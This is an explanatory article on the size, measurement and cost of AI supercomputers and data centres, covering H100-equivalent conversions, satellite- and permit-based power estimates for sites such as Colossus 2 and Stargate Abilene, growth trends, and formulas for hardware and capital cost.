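# What AI supercomputers cost, how large they are, and what they are used for

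## What an AI supercomputer is and how its size is stated

An AI supercomputer is a system of AI chips on one campus, large enough to train large AI models. The largest known one in late 2026 is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such sites through satellite images and building permits, estimates that it has the computing capacity of nearly 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Better-known supercomputers, such as Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, are far smaller, and governments funded them mainly for science. Owners and researchers state the size of all these machines in chips, operations per second or megawatts, and it is easy to be off by a factor of two when converting between these units.

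### Chips, servers, networks and campuses

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of machine learning, which is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers (matrices). Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) made by Nvidia. Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A server, which supercomputing centres call a node, combines several AI chips with ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and network equipment. Each of the Frontier supercomputer's 9,408 servers holds four AMD AI chips, so Epoch AI counts 37,632 in total.

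Chips are harder to count in newer hardware because one product name can refer to several things. Nvidia's GB200 is a package containing two B200 GPUs, and the GB200 NVL72 server holds 36 of these packages, or 72 GPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, an industry source that reports "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 B200 GPUs. Reading the figure as 50,000 packages would double the GPU count.

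A fast network joins the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one problem. If the network is slow, chips sit idle waiting for each other's results, and a training run takes longer. An owner can fix this by installing a better network, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates would cost roughly 10 to 20% of the price of the whole system. The campus is the site that houses the servers and network, often in several neighbouring buildings.

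An AI supercomputer can be used for training, inference and simulation. Training adjusts an AI model's internal numbers until the model performs well on its training examples. Many experiments come before the final training run, which produces the released model. Inference means running a trained model, for instance to answer users. Simulation means using equations to compute how a physical system behaves, as in climate, fusion or weapons work.

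### Operations per second and precision

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second. The usual figure for a machine is a theoretical peak:

Performance = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip

Real workloads run well below peak performance. To estimate how large a machine a known training run needed, Pilz and colleagues assume that the run achieved 40% of the peak.

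The peak also depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Pilz and colleagues compare it to writing a sum of money as $15,228,349,053.84 or as $15 billion. The short form loses detail but takes less memory and less work to handle. Much simulation needs 64 bits. AI training mostly used 32 bits until the 2010s and moved to 16 late in that decade, and Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8. An H100 does about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits and twice as many at 8, so a FLOP/s figure is hard to interpret without its precision.

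### H100-equivalents

To compare machines with different chips, analysts convert performance into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match it at 8-bit precision:

H100-equivalents = 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is half the figure on Nvidia's data sheet, which lists 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for the H100. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that skips part of the arithmetic when the tables contain enough zeros. As far as Epoch AI knows, training runs generally don't use it. The figure for the chip being compared with the H100 also has to be halved, or the answer will be wrong by a factor of two.

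Frontier's AMD chips are no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so the machine's peak is about 1.44 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at either precision. The formula gives about 7,280 H100-equivalents, which matches Epoch AI's database. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists 14,566 for the same machine in one table because it divides by the H100's 16-bit rate there. Both figures are valid, but a comparison between two machines only works if their figures are based on the same precision.

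Even a correct conversion is approximate. Epoch AI recommends using the unit to get a "sense" of scale and considers it a weak measure for machines from before about 2021. It is also a poor measure of inference performance, which can depend more on the speed of a chip's memory than on the speed of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H20 has about one-seventh of the H100's raw performance, but Pilz and colleagues note that it does about as well on some inference work.

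### Megawatts and node-hours

Power is the other common measure of size, because outsiders often know a site's electricity supply before they know its chips. IT power is the peak demand of the computing equipment alone, while facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses. Facility power divided by IT power is the peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence. At these ratios, a machine with 100 MW of IT power needs a supply of 120 to 140 MW. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, since chips are sometimes idle and need maintenance.

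Publications often don't state which of these a figure refers to. TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's supercomputers twice a year, lists Frontier at 24.6 MW, while Epoch AI's data lists it at 40 MW. The first figure is the average power draw during a test, and the second is the system's peak capacity.

Megawatts and FLOP/s describe what a machine could do at any moment. Public supercomputing centres measure how much a machine was used over a year in node-hours. A node-hour is one server in use for one hour. Frontier's 9,408 servers could supply at most about 82 million node-hours in a year (9,408 × 8,760 hours). Centres allocate time to research projects in this unit, so their records can show who used a machine and for what. The amount of computing in a node-hour varies between machines because servers differ in the number and speed of their chips.

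### Which machines count

Pilz and colleagues assembled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, which is still the main public source on how ownership of these machines changed over that period. A system qualifies if it contains AI chips, is on one contiguous campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer when it first went into operation. The threshold is relative because hardware improves so fast that a fixed threshold high enough to be meaningful in 2025 would have excluded nearly every machine from 2019. In March 2025, when the leading system had 200,000 H100-equivalents, a new machine needed 2,000 to qualify, whereas fewer than 1,000 were enough before August 2024. Epoch AI, which took over the dataset, later adopted a fixed minimum of 1,000 H100s for machines from after 2024, according to its *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025).

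Pilz and colleagues adopted the campus rule as a compromise. They also considered counting single buildings, everything within a few miles, or any set of chips able to train a large model together, wherever the chips were. Public reports seldom give enough detail about locations and networks to apply the last two definitions. The campus rule splits up some machines that work as one. Google DeepMind and OpenAI, for example, have reportedly trained models across several campuses. Epoch AI has since replaced the dataset with a database of AI data centres, which groups buildings up to roughly 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. The same site can therefore have a different size in the two collections.

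The definition is based on what a machine can do, so Frontier and El Capitan (at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California) both qualify, whatever share of their time goes to AI. Epoch AI eventually renamed the collection "GPU clusters", partly because many of these systems do work unrelated to AI.

The older TOP500 ranking, by contrast, covers public scientific machines well but misses most of those that companies own. According to TOP500's *About* page, the list dates from 1993 and ranks systems only by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations, a test called Linpack. The rules require full 64-bit arithmetic and exclude methods that compute a rough answer at lower precision and then refine it. Linpack is a reasonable test for scientific computing but a misleading one for AI. Microsoft's Eagle, which uses H100 chips, and Japan's Fugaku, which has only CPUs, are fairly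 close on Linpack, at 5.6 × 10¹⁷ and 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But Eagle is nearly seven times faster at 8 bits, according to figures from Pilz and colleagues. The current leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, also runs on CPUs alone. It took first place in June 2026 but came fourth on a separate test that allows lower precision, with less than half the speed of El Capitan, as TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports.

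The choice of test distorts the order of the machines on the list, but the absence of so many others seems to have more to do with the ranking being voluntary. Running Linpack ties up a machine and its engineers when they could be training models or serving customers, and companies often prefer not to reveal to competitors what they own. The 2026 top ten includes one machine from a cloud or AI company, Eagle, in seventh place. Colossus, the 200,000-chip system that xAI had running in Memphis by March 2025, is missing, though it had about fourteen times Eagle's capacity in H100-equivalents. Even at half of Eagle's Linpack speed per chip, it would have scored nearly 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, well ahead of LineShine's 2.2 × 10¹⁸.

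National secrecy also leaves gaps in the TOP500 list. Pilz and colleagues report that Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022. LineShine was later submitted, but no other big Chinese system had followed by the November 2026 edition of TOP500 (2026).

### From science to industry

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a government machine at Oak Ridge used in many fields of science. In 2025 the leader belonged to a company founded to build AI models. The figures below come from Pilz and colleagues, with performance given at 16-bit precision.

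| Date | Leading machine | Owner | AI chips | Power | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | Public, US | 27,648 | 13 MW | 3.46 × 10¹⁸ |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | Public, China | about 108,000 | unknown | 5.95 × 10¹⁸ |
| June 2022 | Frontier | Public, US | 37,632 | 40 MW | 1.44 × 10¹⁹ |
| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | Meta | 24,576 | 40 MW | 2.43 × 10¹⁹ |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 | about 300 MW | 1.98 × 10²⁰ |

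OceanLight is a doubtful entry because its processors work mainly as CPUs, and the researchers were unsure whether to count them as AI chips. Between Summit and Colossus, the number of chips rose about sevenfold and performance rose 57-fold, so better chips contributed about as much as additional ones. The performance of the leading public systems rose 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for the leading company systems. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to investment, which paid for larger machines once models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 had shown commercial promise; these machines produced better models and attracted more investment.

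Across the whole dataset, companies' share of performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest belongs to mixed ventures. But the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and its coverage is uneven. It includes about 43% of Meta's chips, less than 4% of Google's TPUs and none of Apple's chips. Governments publish much more about their machines than companies do, so most of the missing capacity probably belongs to companies, and the 80% figure for companies is more likely too low than too high.

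The dataset's figure of 80% for companies' share of capacity in 2025 could be too low by 16 percentage points or more. Suppose the dataset included every public and mixed machine that year, and companies owned everything it missed. Public and mixed owners would then hold a fifth of the 10 to 20% of world capacity that the dataset covers, which is 2 to 4% of the total, and companies would hold the remaining 96 to 98%. Companies' true share plausibly lies between 80% and that level.

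The 40% for 2019 is less certain, because the coverage estimates for companies and chip types describe the situation around the start of 2025. If company machines were as badly under-reported in 2019, companies may already have owned more than half. Pilz and colleagues consider the shift large and robust, and the growth rates of the leading machines also support this, but the exact size of the rise is less certain. Epoch AI's newer database has better coverage, about 46% of global AI computing capacity in December 2026 (90% interval: 30–79%), but it is mostly limited to sites that opened in 2024 or later, so it cannot settle what happened before then.

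Who owns a machine is also an imperfect guide to how it is used. Universities and governments can rent company machines through cloud services, though most academic groups can't afford to rent more than a few thousand chips. A public machine in the dataset may also run simulations most of the time. If so, the public share in 2019 overstates how much AI work governments and universities were doing. Knowing a machine's size and owner still leaves open what it costs, what it is used for, and who does AI research without one, on the consumer GPUs sold for personal computers.

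## Measuring a machine's power, chips and land from outside

Companies seldom publish the size of their largest machines, but the machines are hard to hide. Nearly all the electricity a campus uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Local authorities also require permits for such sites and often post them online. Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images and permits, and anyone who buys a few images can repeat the work for a single site.

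### Finding a site and reading its equipment

The search for an AI data centre usually starts with an announcement, a news story or a social media post that names a town or county. Free images from Google Earth or Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are enough to find freshly cleared land there. Sentinel-2's images are coarse, but new ones arrive about every three days, so they also show roughly when construction began and when the roofs went on. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has large cooling units with fans on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Epoch AI knew only the county of one Amazon campus in Mississippi, but found it because the buildings looked like Amazon's in Indiana.

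The next step is to count the cooling units. This takes commercial images with a resolution of about 30 cm per pixel, sharp enough to show each unit's type and the number and size of its fans. The analysts worked out how a unit's capacity depends on these features from the specifications of several hundred cooling products.

Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a site normally needs an air quality permit. The application gives the number and capacity of the generators, and often includes blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Many owners install enough backup power to run the whole site at its peak, so total generator capacity gives a second estimate of facility power. The largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than that, so an estimate from generators alone can be far too low.

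Company statements, such as earnings calls and investor filings, can be more precise than overhead images. But it is hard to tell whether a figure covers the servers, all the IT equipment or the whole facility.

Buildings on a campus open one at a time, so every estimate also needs a date. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. Images can improve on this assumption. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) treats one building in Texas as running and its neighbour as unfinished, partly because cars were neatly parked beside the first and construction trucks beside the second. For a Chinese campus, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses water vapour above the cooling towers and the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images as signs of operation.

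### From cooling units to megawatts and chips

Two formulas turn the count of cooling units into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the units also remove from power supplies and lighting, which means their capacity has to be somewhat larger than the IT power. The overhead lies between 1 and the peak PUE. Companies more often publish the ordinary PUE, the same ratio for the energy used over a period such as a year. It tends to be slightly lower than the peak PUE because cooling takes the most power on hot days. Google's averaged 1.09 in 2025, and using that figure in the second formula would understate the electricity supply its sites need.

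If a company has disclosed the number of chips, a different formula gives the IT power:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of everything else in its server. The factor of 1.14 adds the IT equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling count, but seldom has the chip numbers for it. More often the calculation runs the other way, from power to chips:

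Number of chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × 1.14)

An analyst who knows only the chip's rated power can multiply it by 1.74 instead, to cover the rest of the server and the equipment outside it. Analysts often have to guess the type of chip too, based on what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, they would assume a mix of two TPU generations.

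According to Epoch AI's own error analysis, an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If the estimate is 1,000 MW, the true value is probably between about 710 and 1,400 MW, with a one-in-five chance that it lies outside that range. The cooling model appeared more accurate in tests, with results between 77% and 118% of reference values, but its developers had tuned it on the same reference data, so the factor of 1.4 is safer to use.

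### Two worked examples

Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, is a good test of the cooling model because a permit states how much water the cooling system can handle. Satellite images of one building show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these the model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The permit gives a flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, every 3 gallons per minute remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the permitted flow corresponds to 211.7 MW, within 1% of the model's figure.

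The match confirms the cooling capacity, but the building's IT power is much lower. If the PUE is at most 1.2, Google's default peak value, the first formula gives at least 175 MW, about twice the published estimates. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* lists 158 MW for the first two buildings together, or 79 MW each, and Cleanview's *Omaha*, an entry in a commercial project tracker, gives 87 MW for the first. Some of the towers may be spares, since Epoch AI (2026) judged both buildings to be running close to full capacity when vapour was rising from only five of the seven towers at each. Five towers could still cool about 150 MW, so spares don't explain the whole gap. Epoch AI also had a permit with data on the backup generators, which may be why it settled on a lower number.

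The estimate of Omaha's computing capacity is less stable than that of its power. In August 2026, Epoch AI's data listed the site at 237 MW and 339,000 H100-equivalents. A month later, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) listed the same power but only 199,000 H100-equivalents. Presumably the analysts had changed their assumption about which TPUs were inside, since the September list includes two older types, the v5e and v5p.

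Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus that Oracle equips for OpenAI, has eight similar buildings and is much better documented. Epoch AI had six figures for the facility power of each building, some reported directly and others estimated from cooling or chips. The highest, 190 MW, was 1.37 times the lowest, 139 MW, and the analysts chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value.

Crusoe, the company developing the site, reported that each building has 103 MW of IT power. Dividing the building's 147 MW of facility power by this figure gives a peak PUE of 1.43, close to the default of 1.4 for companies other than the largest cloud providers. The whole campus has 824 MW of IT power and nearly 1,180 MW of facility power, so news stories can correctly describe it as either a 0.8 GW or a 1.2 GW site.

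In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW. That is exactly 103 MW per building, so there is little doubt about how much power each one draws. The opening date of the last two is less certain because Oracle didn't give one. Epoch AI assumed that they opened by November, since an earlier building had taken seven months from a similar stage.

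The third formula gives the number of chips. SpaceX has reported about 210 MW for 110,000 chips in the same type of Nvidia server, or 1.91 kW per chip. One Abilene building should then hold 103,000 kW ÷ (1.91 kW × 1.14), or about 47,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 50,000.

### Misread cooling and a disputed gigawatt

The cooling formula gives a badly wrong estimate if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, it mistook the air-cooled condensers outside one building for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Air-cooled condensers need a different model.

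Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside to count. For the company's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, one of the largest AI sites in the world, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) relies on roofs, generators, permits and a remark by the head of Amazon Web Services. He said in October 2025 that about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which fitted the seven buildings the analysts believed to be open, with a combined 398 MW. According to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), the campus became "fully operational" that same month, but Amazon planned 30 buildings, so the term can evidently mean that the first phase is running.

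The best-known disagreement about such an estimate involved Colossus 2 in Memphis. On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building it, announced that it was operating as the world's first gigawatt training cluster and would grow to 1.5 GW in April. Two days later Epoch AI objected that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 GPUs at full power, even in winter, and would probably not reach 1 GW until May. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, republished by 3DTested (2026), put the cooling capacity at 350 MW. At the 1.91 kW per chip used for Abilene, 550,000 GPUs would need about 1.05 GW of IT power, about three times what the site could cool.

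Counts of this equipment are fairly easy to reproduce. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported 119 chillers on the site in August 2025 and estimated their capacity at roughly 200 MW. Epoch AI counted 121 two weeks later and estimated the same capacity.

SpaceX, which has since absorbed xAI, later supported the lower estimate in an investor filing. It described a first cluster of about 110,000 processors with 210 MW of "compute power". In *Colossus 2* (2026), Epoch AI interprets this as server power, which gives 210 × 1.14 = 239 MW of IT power, and believes nothing else was running in January. At a peak PUE of 1.4, facility power would have been about 335 MW, so even on this more generous measure the announced figure was too high by a factor of three.

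A second cluster of similar size brought the site to 490 MW in April, and a larger expansion brought it to 946 MW in June. By then, estimates from the filing, the cooling equipment and the gas turbines all fell between 850 and 950 MW. Epoch AI had forecast a gigawatt in May. The June figure is just short of 1 GW of IT power but corresponds to between 1.1 and 1.3 GW of facility power, so whether the forecast was right depends on which of the two is used. The site still had only about 440,000 of the 550,000 GPUs.

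### The largest sites

These were the five largest known AI data centres in Epoch AI's ranking at the start of December 2026. The last column shows computing capacity divided by IT power.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
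| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |

Amazon's campus is second by power but third by computing capacity, because its Trainium2 chips do about a third less work per megawatt than the Nvidia chips at the other sites. The five sites account for 28% of the 15.7 GW of IT power at all 99 sites in the database. Together, the 99 sites could draw 20.4 GW of facility power, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

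The order of the largest sites is uncertain because Colossus 2's estimate is only 1.2 times New Carlisle's, well within the usual error, and because analysts keep revising their data. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026), as updated on 6 November, put New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second with 946 MW. A later version with 96 sites kept that order but omitted Prometheus, which Epoch AI had listed in June as a former record holder. The version with 99 sites restored Prometheus and added 300 MW to Colossus 2. Any such ranking should therefore include its date, and it may omit large sites.

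### Land and floor space

Measuring land is easier than measuring power. Epoch AI traced the edge of the cleared ground on Sentinel-2 images with the free measuring tool in the Copernicus browser, then checked the result against published blueprints and property reports. The traced areas include substations next to the buildings but not power plants further away.

| Site | Main buildings | Whole site | IT power |
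|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | 0.07 km² | 0.39 km² | 340 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 0.36 km² | 3.5 km² | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | not available | 4.9 km² | 1,037 MW |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | not available | 11 km² | 1,632 MW planned |

Land is a poor guide to a machine's size. Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis site, has about 870 MW per square kilometre, and Abilene has about 235. Colossus 2, the largest machine, began with a warehouse of about 93,000 square metres and two adjacent plots that add only 0.4 square kilometres, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. The area for New Carlisle, 1,200 acres, comes from DataCenterNews, and the power of Colossus 1 comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026).

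Building floor area is more useful because it can reveal a bad power estimate. Abilene's buildings have about 2.3 kW of IT power per square metre, Google's first building in Omaha about 2.8 and Colossus 1 about 4.7. An estimate several times higher than these, like the first one for Fairwater, is a reason to recheck the type of cooling.

The cabinets of Frontier, a public machine at Oak Ridge, cover well under 1,000 square metres, while the main building of Colossus 1 covers about 73,000. These figures exaggerate the difference, since the second includes aisles, electrical rooms and everything else under the roof. Colossus 1 has about 38 times Frontier's computing power, measured in H100-equivalents.

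### Huawei's campus at Horinger

The same method works in countries where companies disclose less, though with more guesswork about the chips. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has four buildings with the dense cooling typical of AI work, three of which were operating by August 2026. *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, from the Spanish technology site Xataka, gives Epoch AI's main figures for the four buildings as 286 MW based on the cooling equipment, compared with 304 MW for the substation and 230 MW for the backup generators. Epoch AI also allows for empty racks, because rack occupancy in the district is reportedly about 76%. That leaves 170 MW of IT power for the three open buildings and about 216 MW once the fourth opens.

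Horinger holds an estimated 113,000 Huawei Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That was 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity in early November 2026, or 5.5% using the newer estimate for Colossus 2. Horinger's power capacity is about 14% of Colossus 2's. The computing gap is wider than the power gap because Nvidia's newest chips deliver about 2.5 times as much computing per watt as Huawei's, according to SemiAnalysis figures quoted by Xataka. The estimates for the two sites imply the same ratio.

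Horinger shows how far behind Huawei's chips are, but it may not be the largest Chinese site. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Alibaba's Zhangbei campus had about 130,000 H100-equivalents, 9% of the newest figure for Colossus 2. The energy company Envision is planning a larger campus in Inner Mongolia. It has built the first 120 MW and wants to reach 800 MW of IT capacity by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. That would nearly match Abilene's power, but with chips as efficient as Horinger's, the campus would have about 380,000 H100-equivalents, little more than a third of Abilene's computing capacity.

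### How fast the largest site grows

Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI calculated this rate in June 2026 by fitting an exponential curve to ten successive records. Later figures imply the same rate, with capacity rising from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to nearly 1.5 million at Colossus 2 in December 2026.

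The analysts had only ten estimates, so they tested how much errors in them could matter. They changed the sizes and dates at random within their margins of error and refitted the curve 1,000 times. Most of the refitted curves showed growth of between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. For leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, Pilz and colleagues had found a doubling every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. Growth may have sped up since 2024, but the data can't establish it because the earlier rate falls within the new range.

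Power has grown more slowly than computing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3 times a year. In the earlier dataset, it doubled every twelve months. If both recent trends are right, computing per megawatt at the leading site has risen by roughly 40% a year. The two trends aren't independent, though, since many of the computing estimates come from power and an assumed chip efficiency.

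Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two campuses should then bring the record back to the trend. One in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, is projected to have 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion is projected to have 3.7 million at the start of 2028. The largest planned site by power is Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW in 2028.

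Plans of this size often fail. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute, which advises the data-centre industry, expects developers to build only half of the proposed data centres above 100 MW, and only half of those built to reach their projected power. It therefore concludes that 25% of the planned power will be in use. That figure leaves out the power of sites that open but fall short of their projections, so on the same assumptions the true share should be somewhat higher. Epoch AI's forecasts include only projects that are already under construction and have a good chance of completion, so these projects are less likely to fail than the average proposal. They can still stall, as when work on the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin paused in January 2025.

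## Estimating what a machine costs to build

The hardware cost of an AI supercomputer covers its chips, servers and network. The capital cost also includes the building, land, cooling and electrical works, which usually make it about 50% higher than the hardware cost. Publications often give one figure without specifying which cost it is. Estimates of hardware cost naturally start from the number of chips, and estimates of capital cost from IT power.

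### From chips to hardware cost

Pilz and colleagues use this formula when an owner hasn't published a price:

Hardware cost = number of chips × price per chip × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The factor of 1.64 adds the rest of the server. It is the average ratio of a complete server's cost to the cost of its GPUs, across three generations of Nvidia chips. The factor of 1.23 adds the network between servers, which makes up about 19% of the final hardware cost (1 ÷ 0.81 = 1.23). The last factor takes off 15% because large buyers usually negotiate a discount. Together, the three factors raise the chip bill by about 71%.

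The researchers estimated that the hardware for Colossus, which has 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion. Under the formula, that implies a price of about $20,400 per chip. At $30,000 per chip, the hardware would have cost $10.3 billion.

The price per chip is therefore the most important input, but it is hard to find because most suppliers don't publish wholesale prices. Pilz and colleagues relied on retailers and expert reports, using the latest price from before each machine opened. Google didn't sell its TPUs at the time, so the researchers inferred a price from the performance and manufacturing cost of similar Nvidia chips.

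The discount is also partly a guess. The researchers chose 15% because it made their estimates fit the reported costs best. Analysts at the bank Citi had implied that Microsoft paid 33% less than other buyers, which would mean an average discount of about 16% if Microsoft and the others bought equal amounts. US national laboratories seem to get much larger discounts, and Oak Ridge reportedly paid close to half price for the GPUs in Summit.

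Given these uncertainties, Pilz and colleagues expect the true hardware cost to be within a factor of three of their estimate in 90% of cases. For Colossus, that means a range of about $2.3 billion to $21 billion.

### From power to capital cost

The second method needs only the IT power:

Capital cost = IT power × $38 billion per gigawatt

Epoch AI divides the $38 billion into $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for construction, which includes land and utility works. It applies the same factor to every site, regardless of which chips the site uses or when it opens, because the price of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat.

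In the summer of 2026, Epoch AI put the IT power of Colossus 2 at 946 MW. The formula gives a cost of $35.9 billion, of which $24.6 billion is computing equipment and $11.4 billion is construction. Epoch AI's own figure is $35.8 billion, and the difference is presumably due to rounding. The December estimate of 1,246 MW would bring the cost to about $47 billion. For early 2027, Epoch AI projects 1,531 MW and $58 billion.

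Counting chips is the better method when their type, number and approximate price are known, because it reflects what the owner bought. The power method is better when the only evidence comes from satellite images and permits, or when the estimate should include the building. However, it ignores differences in chip prices. It gives about $39 billion for Amazon's campus in New Carlisle. This assumes that Amazon's own Trainium2 chips cost as much per watt as Nvidia's, but Amazon doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on them, so the true figure is probably lower.

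When there is enough information to use both methods, each can serve as a check on the other. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus had 278 MW of IT power in March 2025. At $26 billion per gigawatt, its computing equipment would have cost $7.2 billion, close to the $7 billion that Pilz and colleagues estimated. This agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates are not fully independent because both draw on Epoch AI's hardware data.

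In June 2026, Colossus 2 had about 440,000 GPUs and, by the power method, $24.6 billion of computing equipment. The chip formula gives the same total if each GPU cost about $32,600. A reliable quote far from that price would be a reason to doubt one of the two estimates.

### Comparing the estimate with SpaceX's accounts

SpaceX reports capital spending for its AI business separately. The first two spending figures in the table come from SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the June 2026 version of its IPO prospectus. Fortune (2026) reports the second-quarter figure, and *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026) reports the third-quarter figure. The last column shows the company's total computing capacity, according to SpaceX, Fortune (2026) and Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* (2026).

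| Period | Capital spending on AI | Capacity at end of period |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $12.7 billion | 0.8 GW |
| January to March 2026 | $7.7 billion | 1.0 GW |
| April to June 2026 | $15.8 billion | 1.4 GW |
| July to September 2026 | $16.4 billion | 1.7 GW |

SpaceX spent $20.4 billion from the start of 2025 to the end of March 2026, while the parts of Colossus 2 in operation a week later had an estimated cost of $18.6 billion. By the end of June, the spending had reached $36.3 billion and the estimate $35.8 billion. The figures are close partly by coincidence, because they measure different things.

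Capital spending covers everything the AI business buys, not just Colossus 2. It includes the 30,000 chips added to Colossus 1 in July 2025 and equipment for buildings that haven't opened. The company also plans to buy $2.8 billion of gas turbines over three years, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* (2026).

Epoch AI estimates the capital needed to fund the part of a site that is already operating, but the owner may have paid for the chips months before they were switched on, or may still be repaying a loan for them years later.

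Leases and rebates complicate the comparison. At the end of March 2026, SpaceX owed at least $5.8 billion in future lease payments across all its businesses, and leased equipment may not count as capital spending. In the first quarter, it received $1.2 billion more in product rebates than a year earlier. The prospectus doesn't name the products, but if they were chips, SpaceX paid less for them than its capital spending suggests.

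A fairer test of the $38 billion factor compares all of SpaceX's AI spending with all of its new capacity. Between the end of 2024 and September 2026, the company spent $52.7 billion and grew from 0.3 GW to 1.7 GW, which is about $38 billion per gigawatt added. The match with the factor is misleading because SpaceX counts the power drawn by its GPUs and leaves out cooling and other overheads. If its measure corresponds to server power, IT power is 1.14 times as large, and the cost is $33 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

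SpaceX rounds its capacity to the nearest 0.1 GW, so the result could be between about $31 billion and $35 billion. That is somewhat below Epoch AI's factor, but close for a method that doesn't account for which chips a company bought or what it paid for them.

### Common errors

Different sources put the cost of Colossus 1 at $7 billion and $12.9 billion. The lower figure, from Pilz and colleagues, is the hardware cost in March 2025. Epoch AI puts the capital cost for the same month at $10.5 billion, so the building and its equipment account for about $3.5 billion of the gap. The other $2.4 billion comes from later growth, as the site expanded from 278 to 340 MW.

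Confusing facility power with IT power produces errors of a similar size. Stargate Abilene's 824 MW of IT power gives a capital cost of $31.3 billion. Applying the same cost per megawatt to its 1,180 MW of facility power gives $44.8 billion, which is 43% too high. Epoch AI's typical figure for facility power, $30 billion per gigawatt, still overestimates Abilene's cost at $35.4 billion, because the site's overheads are higher than average. Converting to IT power first is safer.

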